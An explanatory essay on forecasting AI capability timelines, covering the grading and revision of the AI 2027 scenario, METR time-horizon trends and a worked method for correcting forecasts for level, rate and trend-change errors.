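The authors did not think this timetable was more likely than not. Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027 when he began the first draft, but it had moved to 2028 by publication, and co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes several newspapers for later comparing the authors' new medians with 2027, which had only been their most likely year. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was December 2030, more than three years after 2027 but only about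 two and a half years after his median at publication.

A separate model of when AI would overtake human programmers accompanied the story. It relied heavily on METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that an AI model completes 80% of the time. METR measures a task's length by timing skilled people, and the AI model itself may need only minutes for an hour-long task. The people METR timed were new to the tasks. Experts doing familiar work would be faster, which would shorten the same model's time horizon.

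In the simpler version of the model, the forecasters projected the growth of the 80% time horizon from 15 minutes in early 2025 to the length needed for a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. Lifland put that length at ten years of human work, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic put it at a month and a half.

In June 2025 a computational physicist, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, went through the model's code. The forecasters had given about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on forever. The whole infinite series adds up to

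4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite 45 months after the start, whatever its starting value and whatever time horizon a superhuman coder needs. When a Reddit user cut the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

The critique also ran the model backwards, which implied that AI research in 2025 was going 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup from AI was 3–30%. A widely shared graph of the scenario's time horizons didn't come from the model, and Lifland checked it and agreed that it was unrepresentative. Titotal showed that very different forecasts could fit METR's measurements. Two curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted the data about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon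 and the other only a few months of work. Across six defensible-looking curves, forecasts for the arrival of superhuman coders ranged from less than a year away to never.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* thanks titotal for finding a few mistakes, disagrees with most of the other criticisms and denies that the model was bad. But Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, citing fixes to the model and evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down. In December the project replaced the model, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts full coding automation three to five years later than the old one did. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

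### The four-step correction

The project's researchers also had a way to correct the scenario without a model. Forecasters write a detailed path, wait, check whether events are roughly following it, and estimate the pace multiplier (actual speed divided by predicted speed). They then stretch or shrink the rest of the path accordingly.

In February 2026, ten months after publication, the AI Futures Project put the multiplier at about 0.65. The scenario's takeoff, from full coding automation to superintelligence, ran from January to December 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The researchers then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

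This method assumes a proportional slip. At 65% of the predicted pace, the world had covered about six of the scenario's first nine months by the end of 2025, leaving it three months behind. A reader of the October 2025 check might have taken its "one month behind" to mean a fixed delay. If the three-month lag were fixed, the takeoff would begin in April 2027 instead of December 2027. Ten months of grades could not rule out a fixed delay, because nearly all the predictions had lead times of less than a year.

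### How much the 65% depended on the grader

The researchers graded 15 numerical predictions, and the multiplier varied considerably depending on how they averaged them. The last column applies each multiplier to the full 21 months before the takeoff.

| Measure | Pace multiplier | Takeoff begins |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average across categories | 0.58 | April 2028 |
| Headline estimate | 0.65 | December 2027 |
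| Mean of the single predictions | 0.75 | August 2027 |
| Median of the single predictions | 0.84 | May 2027 |
| Time horizon, against the graph the authors had shared | 0.66 | November 2027 |
| Time horizon, against a typical run of their 2025 model | 1.04 | December 2026 |

Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly growing on schedule. If those seven averaged exactly 1, the other eight averaged only 0.53. The AI Futures Project preferred to average by category, so that computing power would count once, because it saw the main uncertainty as how capable an AI a given amount of computing power produces. This is reasonable, but it moves the predicted takeoff by months without any new evidence about AI.

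The time horizon results differ by even more because the two rows compare the same METR measurements with different baselines. The graph shared in 2025 contained an error and showed time horizons rising faster than in the model that was supposed to have produced it. Time horizons were growing at two-thirds of the pace predicted by the graph but were slightly ahead of the model. Grading a forecast later therefore requires a record of the exact predicted path.

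The multiplier depends on the grading date, because benchmark scores change only when a company releases a new model. AI 2027 predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score by then was 74.5%. That is 2.5 of the 13 predicted points, a multiplier of 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored 82% at the end of September. If the deadline was August 31, grading four weeks later would have raised the multiplier to 0.64.

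The worst-performing category was how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research, which got a grade of 17%. The forecasters said this was mainly because they had lowered their estimate of what the speed-up was in early 2025, when the scenario began. That spring, METR had run a controlled trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. By the end of 2025, the forecasters thought the speed-up had reached about the level they had originally assumed for the start.

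This is a level error, but the multiplier treats it as a rate error. Suppose forecasters believe that AI makes research 1.2 times as fast today and will make it 1.4 times as fast in nine months. They later learn that the true figures were 1.0 at the start and 1.2 after nine months. The speed-up grew by the predicted amount, but it has only reached the level where the forecast began. The pace multiplier is therefore zero, and applying that pace to the rest of the forecast means that no later milestone ever arrives. The sensible correction is to add a single nine-month delay.

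### A second grade in August 2026

In August 2026 the researchers repeated the exercise and got 70–90%. Full coding automation, the takeoff's first milestone, would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% and in early 2028 at 60%. They define full coding automation as the point at which the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* removed some old predictions from the list, so the rise from 65% is not purely a measure of faster progress. Removing the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had lagged, would have raised the multiplier, while removing the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had been mostly on schedule, probably lowered it. The researchers also acknowledged that "pace" was an unnatural way to describe the speed-up from AI, since so much of the lag in that speed-up came from the revised starting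 point.

Some of the scenario's misses can't be measured as a pace of progress. Its chapter on mid-2026 described the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects and giving them priority for computing power. The researchers saw no sign of this and thought they would have heard if it had happened. A multiplier can represent a delay in such an event, but not the possibility that it will never happen.

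The same update introduced a simple model that handles level errors better. It is based on the coding speed-up and assumes that the gain from AI (the speed-up minus 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 at the time, a gain that doubles every five months, and a speed-up of 20 at full coding automation. With these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone arrives in May 2028.

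In this model, a wrong starting point causes a fixed delay. If the speed-up in August 2026 was 1.5, the gain was 0.5, half what Kokotajlo thought, and the milestone comes one doubling time, or five months, later, whether full coding automation requires a speed-up of 20 or 200. A wrong doubling time causes a proportional slip. If the gain doubles every six months instead of five, the wait for every milestone is 20% longer.

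The starting coding speed-up was very uncertain. METR's follow-up study had found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff had estimated their own speed-up at 4 on average. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers, a starting speed-up of 1.04 gives full coding automation in 2030, and a speed-up of 4 gives September 2027.

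### Adjusting by judgement

The authors did not simply publish what their models gave them. The table shows how Kokotajlo's and Lifland's overall medians moved.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Full coding automation | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
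| April 2026 | Full coding automation | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Full coding automation | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Each revision in 2025 moved the forecast dates later, as Hofstadter's law would predict, but in 2026 the dates started moving earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attribute the April change mainly to time horizons. They had assumed that time horizons doubled every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now thought the doubling time was four months and Lifland thought it was 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought full coding automation required from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him.

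Each forecaster also allowed for what the models might have missed. In April 2025 the model's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland gave 2030 because he thought the model might contain errors he didn't know about. If he meant mid-2030, he multiplied the wait by about 1.4. In August 2026 he was glad he had added time, and he did so again, but he added less because the new model had been tested more.

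Brendan Halstead, who helped build the newer model, changed the shape of the forecast as well as its date. The model gave a 70% chance of full coding automation by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and cut the chances to 60% and 80%. This roughly doubled the chance that automation would take longer than that, from just over 10% to 20%. A pace multiplier could not have made this correction for a heavy tail.

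FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the original timeline forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. Its *AI 2027, 6 Months Later* (2025) gives a reason unrelated to time horizons. The scenario needs at least one leading company to devote most of its resources to AI for its own research, but companies might find selling products to the public more attractive. After six months, FutureSearch judged that only Anthropic was focusing heavily on using AI to speed up its own work, though one such company is enough for the scenario.

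Kokotajlo made the smallest allowance. His three modelling methods gave similar dates, and the 75% pace multiplier gave mid-2027, so he moved the combined date one month earlier.

### METR's report on Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

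Their main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The last column below assumes that AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed in every case.

| METR's estimate | Speed compared with the past | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 95% interval for that analysis | 1.5–2.8 | 1.4–2.4 |
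| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 | 1.1–2.5 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Figures that would not have surprised METR | 1.3–3 | 1.2–2.6 |

METR offered two explanations for why its figure was lower when it included all developers. Anthropic's older results may have been understated, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

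Outsiders can check little of this, because the terms of METR's access let Anthropic redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. According to METR, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions include the reasons for the 80%, so readers have to take the most important number for forecasting on trust. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

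Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 Bio Anchors report and now works at METR, had no part in the investigation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress requires researchers' work to speed up by much more than two times. AI progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, and AI help mostly affects the algorithms, so they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work must speed up by roughly the square of the improvement in algorithms, and allowing for uncertainty she estimates four to nine times. Each new improvement is also harder to find than the last, so after months at the faster pace she thinks the required speedup may be about 10 times.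 Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12.

### The reversal of November 10

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which they put five months ahead of AI 2027's schedule. In model forecasts they had published less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

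The factor of 1.7 is for all progress, including the part that comes from computing power, while the scenario's speed-up of 1.9 at the end of 2026 was for software research alone. On Cotra's assumptions, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires software research to go about 2.0 to 2.4 times as fast, which is ahead of the scenario's schedule.

All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher sometime in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. At that stage, a company would rather rely entirely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without it. This milestone is harder than full coding automation, for which Lifland's median had been January 2030. In August he had said that his extra time for unknown errors looked right, but by November his date for the harder milestone was earlier than December 2028, the uncorrected 2025 model's date for superhuman coders.

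The dates still varied with the method. When the forecasters kept only the runs of their model that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November, the median for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 gave a later date, because the speed-up had been growing more slowly in those runs. Simple extrapolations of recent trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The forecasters said they had published quickly and might have made errors, but they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

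Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under, and worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than possible. He argues that past observations are noisy and that, with exponential growth, a small difference in acceleration can move a date a long way.

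In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz also thought that forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He points out that Anthropic's documentation for a model six weeks before had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. In August, Kokotajlo had relied partly on the judgement of Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Adjusting towards the opinions of well-informed colleagues had moved Kokotajlo's estimate the wrong way.

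The economist Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings and then became less comfortable with them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that more computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. AI would then explain less of it, and there would be less reason to expect the pace to keep rising as AI improves. He adds that METR studied the automation of AI research, so its report is no evidence about how quickly an AI that excels at research would match experts in every other field. Lifland and colleagues had put the chance of an AI reaching that level before 2028 at 35–65%.

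### What happened to the multiplier

METR's faster period began in October 2025, and the February grading covered events up to the end of that year. At least six of the nine months used to calculate the 0.65 multiplier therefore came before the acceleration. The multiplier averaged a slower period with the start of a faster one, so using it to stretch the rest of the scenario assumed that the slower pace would return.

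The two results are hard to reconcile if they measure the same quantity. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the world had covered about six scenario months by the end of 2025. To be five months ahead on November 10, it must have covered 24. It would have had to cover the 18 months between them in about ten, which is 1.8 times the pace of a scenario that already included acceleration.

More probably, the two numbers describe different things. The 0.65 was an average over benchmark scores, revenue, company valuations, computing power and the speed-up from AI. The 1.7 covers only the speed-up, and it reflects internal data that the forecasters did not have in February. They had marked down the speed-up more than any other category, based on a trial with early-2025 tools, and the December 2025 model had lengthened their forecasts for much the same reason. Most of the scenario's events in 2027 follow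 from the speed-up, so an error there affects later dates far more than an error about a company's valuation would.

METR's range is wide enough to reverse the result again. If Anthropic is improving its models only 1.3 times as fast as before, AI accounts for a speed-up of about 1.2 times, which on Cotra's assumptions means software research is going 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. That is well below the scenario's 1.9, so the pace multiplier for this category would be below 1.

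The crude multiplier has nevertheless held up better so far than the more elaborate corrections. In February, applying it to the scenario without further adjustment gave a date of December 2027 for full coding automation. At about the same time, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032, both based on a new model and their own adjustments to it. If their November forecasts are right, the multiplier's date was several months too late, while the two medians were years too late.

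## How should a correction be applied to an AI capability forecast?

The people who graded AI 2027 used one number, the pace multiplier, for several different mistakes, so a wrong starting point looked like slow progress. A forecaster who separates the mistakes can correct each one properly. Most dated AI forecasts extend a trend, and they can go wrong in three ways. A level error puts the starting point or endpoint in the wrong place, which causes a fixed delay. A rate error gets the speed between them wrong, which causes a proportional slip. A change of trend means the speed was right when the forecaster measured it but later changed, which can cause a miss of any size.

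### Three errors in one trend

METR's time horizons show how this works. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on November 20 that public AI models had time horizons of up to 27 hours and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A forecaster might ask when they will reach 167 hours, a month of human work, or 2,000 hours, a year of it. If the trend continues, the answer is

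wait = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current time horizon)

Growing from 27 hours to 167 takes 2.6 doublings, or 9.5 months, and growing from 27 hours to 2,000 takes 6.2 doublings, or 22.4 months. The table changes one assumption at a time to illustrate how the errors behave, and is not a forecast.

| Assumption | Months to 167 hours | Months to 2,000 hours | Overrun factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues as measured | 9.5 | 22.4 | 1 and 1 |
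| Level error: each target must be four times longer | 16.7 | 29.6 | 1.8 and 1.3 |
| Rate error: doubling takes 5.4 months | 14.2 | 33.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Change of trend: each doubling takes 10% longer than the last | 10.3 | 29.1 | 1.1 and 1.3 |
| Change of trend: each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 8.7 | 17.3 | 0.9 and 0.8 |

Making a target four times longer adds two doublings, which delays it by 7.2 months whether the target was a month of work or a year. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as long, the wait for either target also becomes 1.5 times as long, so the one-month target slips by 4.7 months and the one-year target by 11.2.

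If the doubling time steadily lengthens or shortens, the forecast error grows faster than the lead time, with no fixed limit in either direction. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, the month-long target slips by less than a month, the year-long target by almost seven months, and a target of 200,000 hours, a century of work, by 40 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time, the same three targets arrive about one, five and 20 months early, and every target, however long, arrives within 36 months.

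Uncertainty about the speed of progress can also give a forecast a heavy tail. The wait is the number of doublings left divided by the number of doublings per year. If a forecaster thinks progress might nearly stop, and finds a speed close to zero about as plausible as one slightly higher, then for large x the chance that the wait exceeds x falls only in proportion to 1/x. This is a power law with a tail exponent of 1, so the forecast has a median but no finite average.

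### How large the errors might be

A benchmark's time horizons depend on how long its tasks take people, which METR often has to estimate. In its January release, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. An error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower all the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. That would move the date of every target by 1.2 doublings, or 4.3 months at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

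The choice of tasks matters about as much. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 38 hours on a different set of machine-learning problems, compared with about 12 hours on METR's suite. The gap is 1.7 doublings, or about six months.

Moving from benchmarks to ordinary work changes the level much more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark results with OpenAI's and Google's figures on how AI performs inside those companies. He estimates that, at 80% success, the same models' time horizons are 33 times as long on benchmarks as inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as inside Google. A factor of 33 is five doublings, so a forecast for real work would come 18 months after the benchmark forecast. He also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted,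 which would be a rate error on top of the level error. His data come from only two companies, and he acknowledges the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of both.

Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time of METR's time horizons at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. It is now about 110 days (3.6 months). WeirdML's problems give a doubling time of 4.8 months, with a range of 3.8 to 5.8. At 4.8 months per doubling, the year-long target would take 30 months instead of 22.

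The falling doubling time is itself a change of trend, and forecasters disagree about whether it will last. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* expected growth in time horizons to slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been spending a rapidly growing share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, and that this share can't keep growing. The post measured tenfold growth a year. METR's 3.6-month doubling time in November 2026 is the same rate, so the slowdown hadn't happened by then. If growth returned at once to the earlier rate of threefold a year, the month-long target would take 20 months to reach and the year-long target 47.

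The time-horizon scale can also cause part of a bend in the trend. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's 228 tasks to estimate how much harder a task becomes for an AI as the time a human needs for it grows. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch can't explain the latest acceleration, because the record time horizon had already reached about an hour in March 2025. But it can distort the rate estimated from a fit that starts with the early models.

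Epoch AI found that several other measures also accelerated from 2024, and suggests that the acceleration may be limited to tasks whose answers a computer can check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that agreement between independent trends is a reason for more confidence, but that no trend can predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

### A correction, step by step

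Suppose that on November 20, 2026, a forecaster starts with METR's trend to estimate when AI agents will be able to do year-long software projects. All the corrections in this example are assumptions chosen to show the method.

1. **Word the milestone.** "AI can do a year of work" could refer to a benchmark or to a job. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes why the difference matters. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't find a single one useful. The forecaster settles on this: an agent that anyone can buy finishes at least ten of 20 software projects that would each take an engineer a year, and the companies that set the projects accept the results.

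2. **Record the uncorrected forecast.** The trend gives 22 months. The forecaster thinks the doubling time could be 20% shorter or 25% longer, so the 10th and 90th percentiles are 18 and 28 months.

3. **Choose a reference class by kind of milestone.** A benchmark score belongs with past forecasts of benchmark scores. This milestone depends on customers accepting the work, so it belongs with forecasts of AI products. The forecaster finds four comparable ones.

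4. **Shift for the level error.** If real projects are as hard for an AI as benchmark tasks four times their length, every percentile moves 7.2 months later.

5. **Stretch for the rate error.** After removing any level errors from the four past forecasts, the forecaster finds a typical overrun factor of 1.5. Four cases are weak evidence, so the factor should shrink towards 1.

6. **Widen for scatter and changes of trend.** The spread should come from how far individual forecasts in the class missed, not from how confident the forecaster feels. The forecaster then adds a 10% chance that growth accelerates and a 5% chance that it stalls for at least ten years.

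7. **Set a date to re-estimate.** The forecaster picks May 20, 2027, before seeing any new results.

The shrinkage in the fifth step uses this formula:

weight = n ÷ (n + σ²/τ²)

corrected factor = (observed factor)^weight

In this formula, n is the number of independent cases, σ is the scatter of individual forecasts, and τ is how far a class's typical factor tends to lie from 1, with σ and τ both measured on a log scale. The forecaster sets σ to 0.4, between the 0.32 of the dam schedules and the 0.69 of short software tasks, and judges τ to be 0.2, which makes the weight n/(n + 4). If the observed factor is 1.5, the correction is 1.08 with one case, 1.22 with four, and 1.40 with 20. Five forecasts that all missed because of the same surprise count as one case.

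This is how the percentiles change, in months from November 2026:

| After this step | 10th percentile | 50th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend as measured | 18 | 22 | 28 |
| Shift by 7.2 months | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| Stretch by 1.22 | 31 | 36 | 43 |
| Widen to the scatter of the class | 21 | 36 | 62 |
| Add possible changes of trend | 19 | 36 | 70 |

The median moves from October 2028 to November 2029, and the 90th percentile moves from March 2029 to October 2032. The 10th percentile moves only from May to June 2028, because the wider spread offsets the later median. A forecaster who only shifted and stretched the dates would have given the milestone less than a 10% chance of arriving before mid-2029.

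If the doubling time is still 3.6 months, public models should reach about 86 hours by May 20, 2027. If it is 1.22 times as long, they should reach about 69 hours. METR's measurements are too imprecise to separate those two numbers, so the forecaster won't learn much from the next one about which rate is right. The forecaster should fit the rate to all the models released since November instead of reacting to the best one. By November 2027, the two rates give about 270 and 180 hours.

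### Three ways to spoil the correction

A correction can easily count the same delay twice. Suppose the four past forecasts predicted milestones 15 months ahead that actually took 22.5 months, mostly because the forecasters misjudged the capability level required. The overrun factor is 1.5, but this level error accounts for 7.2 months of the delay, and removing it leaves a factor of 1.02. A forecaster who adds 7.2 months to a new forecast and then also multiplies the result by 1.22 gets 36 months, when the evidence supports about 30.

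The choice of reference class can also determine the corrected date. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls forecasting in January that the record time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. METR's figure was already 27 hours by November 20, so the overrun factor was at most 0.9, although METR had changed its tasks. The factor was 1.27 for the median dam, 2 for the average software project at Landmark Graphics, and 4 for Musk's April 2019 robotaxi forecast. Applied to the uncorrected 22 months, these factors give dates from July 2028 to May 2034. Forecasters who want a particular date can probably find a class that produces it. They can guard against this by writing down the class and their reasons for choosing it before calculating its factor, and by showing how the date changes under the next most reasonable class.

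Some forecasts have put milestones too late, and stretching them makes them worse. Most forecasts of time horizons since 2024 have been too low. If four independent forecasts had a typical factor of 0.67, the same shrinkage would give 0.82, and the uncorrected forecast of 22 months would become 18.

But even a correction towards earlier dates can count the same error twice. Many of the low forecasts used a doubling time of about seven months. Moving to 3.6 months corrects that error completely. Also multiplying the new wait by 0.51, the ratio of the two doubling times, amounts to assuming that time horizons will double in less than two months. A factor from past misses applies only to a new forecast made with the same method.

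### When a slowdown has a known cause

A forecaster who expects a slowdown for a specific reason can calculate its effect instead of adding a percentage. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did this for computing power. Their model has two parts. Time horizons depend on the computing power used in training, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve as companies spend more computing power on experiments. Both time horizons and computing power grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this they derive a simple rule:

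future growth of time horizon = past growth of time horizon × (future growth of computing power ÷ past growth of computing power)

If the growth rate of computing power halves, the growth rate of time horizons also halves. The researchers tested part of this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms but differ in size. On logarithmic scales, one slope for both families explained 91% of the variation in time horizon with computing power, and 95% after adjusting for the amount of training data. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, and the researchers don't consider two families decisive.

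They then used OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. This moved the projected arrival of the month-long time horizon from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, the projected arrival was seven years later than the simple trend implied, because more of the wait for a harder target falls in the period of slower growth.

That seven-year delay shouldn't be added to other forecasts. The study assumed the old seven-month doubling time, which puts the month-long target after the start of the slowdown. With a 3.6-month doubling time, the target arrives in September 2027, before the slowdown, so there's no delay. A year-long target can still be delayed. If computing growth halves after 12 months, time horizons will have doubled 3.3 times by then, and the remaining 2.9 doublings will take 7.2 months each, making the total wait 33 months instead of 22.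 The slowdown doubles only the part of the wait that remains when it starts, so no fixed delay or single factor can represent it.

The rule assumes that computing power, not research labour, limits progress in algorithms. This excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings at Anthropic rule out the strongest forms of this assumption, because extra research labour has already about doubled the speed of progress without a shortage of computing power. He still finds it plausible that shortages will matter later. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

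An appendix to the 2025 paper adds researchers' labour to the model, so a forecaster can consider both possibilities. Suppose half of past growth came from training and half from better algorithms, and that the algorithms depended equally on computing power and labour. If the growth of computing power halves while labour grows as before, time horizons grow at 63% of their old rate instead of 50%, and their doubling time rises from 3.6 months to 5.8. If AI agents also make the labour supply grow twice as fast, time horizons grow at 88% of their old rate and double every 4.1 months. A forecaster who includes the slowdown in this way has to reduce the general allowance for stalls to avoid counting the same risk twice.

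### Allowances for unknown errors

Forecasters often add or subtract time without being able to say exactly why. The case for doing so is that models are always incomplete. Titotal found mistakes in the AI 2027 model that its builders had missed, and Eli Lifland had already moved his date later than the model's to allow for such errors. Simple adjustments have also sometimes outperformed more careful methods. The February 2026 pace multiplier has held up better so far than the more elaborate corrections to AI 2027, and reference classes did better than simulations in the comparison of 56 construction projects.

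The argument against allowances with no stated reason is that nobody can check whether their size is right. A forecaster can also choose the size that brings the date back to what they already believed. And if several people adjust the same date, their allowances compound. When a model's builder, a forecaster and a planner each add 20% for safety, the wait grows by 73%, which is more than any of them intended.

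Cotra's January forecast suggests a compromise between the long-run trend and the faster recent one. The long-run trend gave her a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours for the end of 2026, and she raised it to 24 because the recent doubling time might be shorter. Starting from the record she used, about five hours, the 135-day doubling time of 2025 would have given about 30 hours. Her figure was close to the geometric mean of the two, as if she had given the trends equal odds. Weighting the trends this way gives a reason for the size of the correction, and the odds can be updated with each new model. In March, when Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. However, that 12-hour estimate had a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours, and her 24 hours ended up close to METR's 27, much closer than the long-run trend would have been.

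So an allowance for unknown errors should be listed separately in the forecast, with its size, a reason if there is one, and a date for removing it. The 10% and 5% in the worked example are such allowances. Anyone who thinks a stall is twice as likely can change the 5% without changing the rest.

Hofstadter's law implies that a forecast should be later but doesn't specify by how much. In April 2025, Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur whose start-up became Google Docs, applied it to AI 2027. Before examining any one step, he expected a schedule with so many difficult steps to take longer than forecast. This is a reasonable starting point, since most records of projects show delays. But many of those records come from people estimating their own work, while AI 2027 forecast the work of companies its writers didn't run. Since 2021, outsiders' forecasts of AI test scores have more often been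 too late than too early.

A prior also has to change with evidence, but the law, taken literally, never does. In November 2026, Lifland and his colleagues judged that AI's speed-up of research had advanced about as far in 19 months as the scenario projected for 24, a factor of 0.8. If Newman's prior were a factor of 1.5 with the weight of four past cases, counting this as one more case would lower it to about 1.3, and three more independent cases like it would lower it to 1.1. Newman's doubts were reasonable in 2025, but the law alone is not enough reason to keep adding 50% to every forecast time.

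### Testing a date before it arrives

It would be wasteful to wait for a forecast's final date to learn whether it's wrong. In late 2025, Greenblatt proposed a way to test one early in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Anthropic had said it expected "powerful AI", at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. It had given few dates for steps along the way, so Greenblatt built a timeline backwards from March 2027, mostly by compressing AI 2027 to 60% of its length. He made the steps easy to compare with later results:

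| Date | Coding speed-up at the company | Engineering tasks AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 | No figure |
| March 2026 | 1.8 | One day of work |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 | Many months |
| December 2026 | Engineering fully automated | All research engineering |

Greenblatt gave Anthropic's date about a 6% chance, mainly because METR's trend pointed to a time horizon of only 16 hours by the end of 2026. He suggested halving METR's figures to estimate performance on a company's own engineering tasks.

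By that test, progress was far behind the timeline in November 2026. Half of 27 hours is 13.5 hours, less than two working days, while the timeline had two weeks in June and many months in September. At 3.6 months per doubling, public models would need another nine months to reach the June step. Companies' unreleased models are stronger, but they would have to be nine months ahead of public models to have reached it by now.

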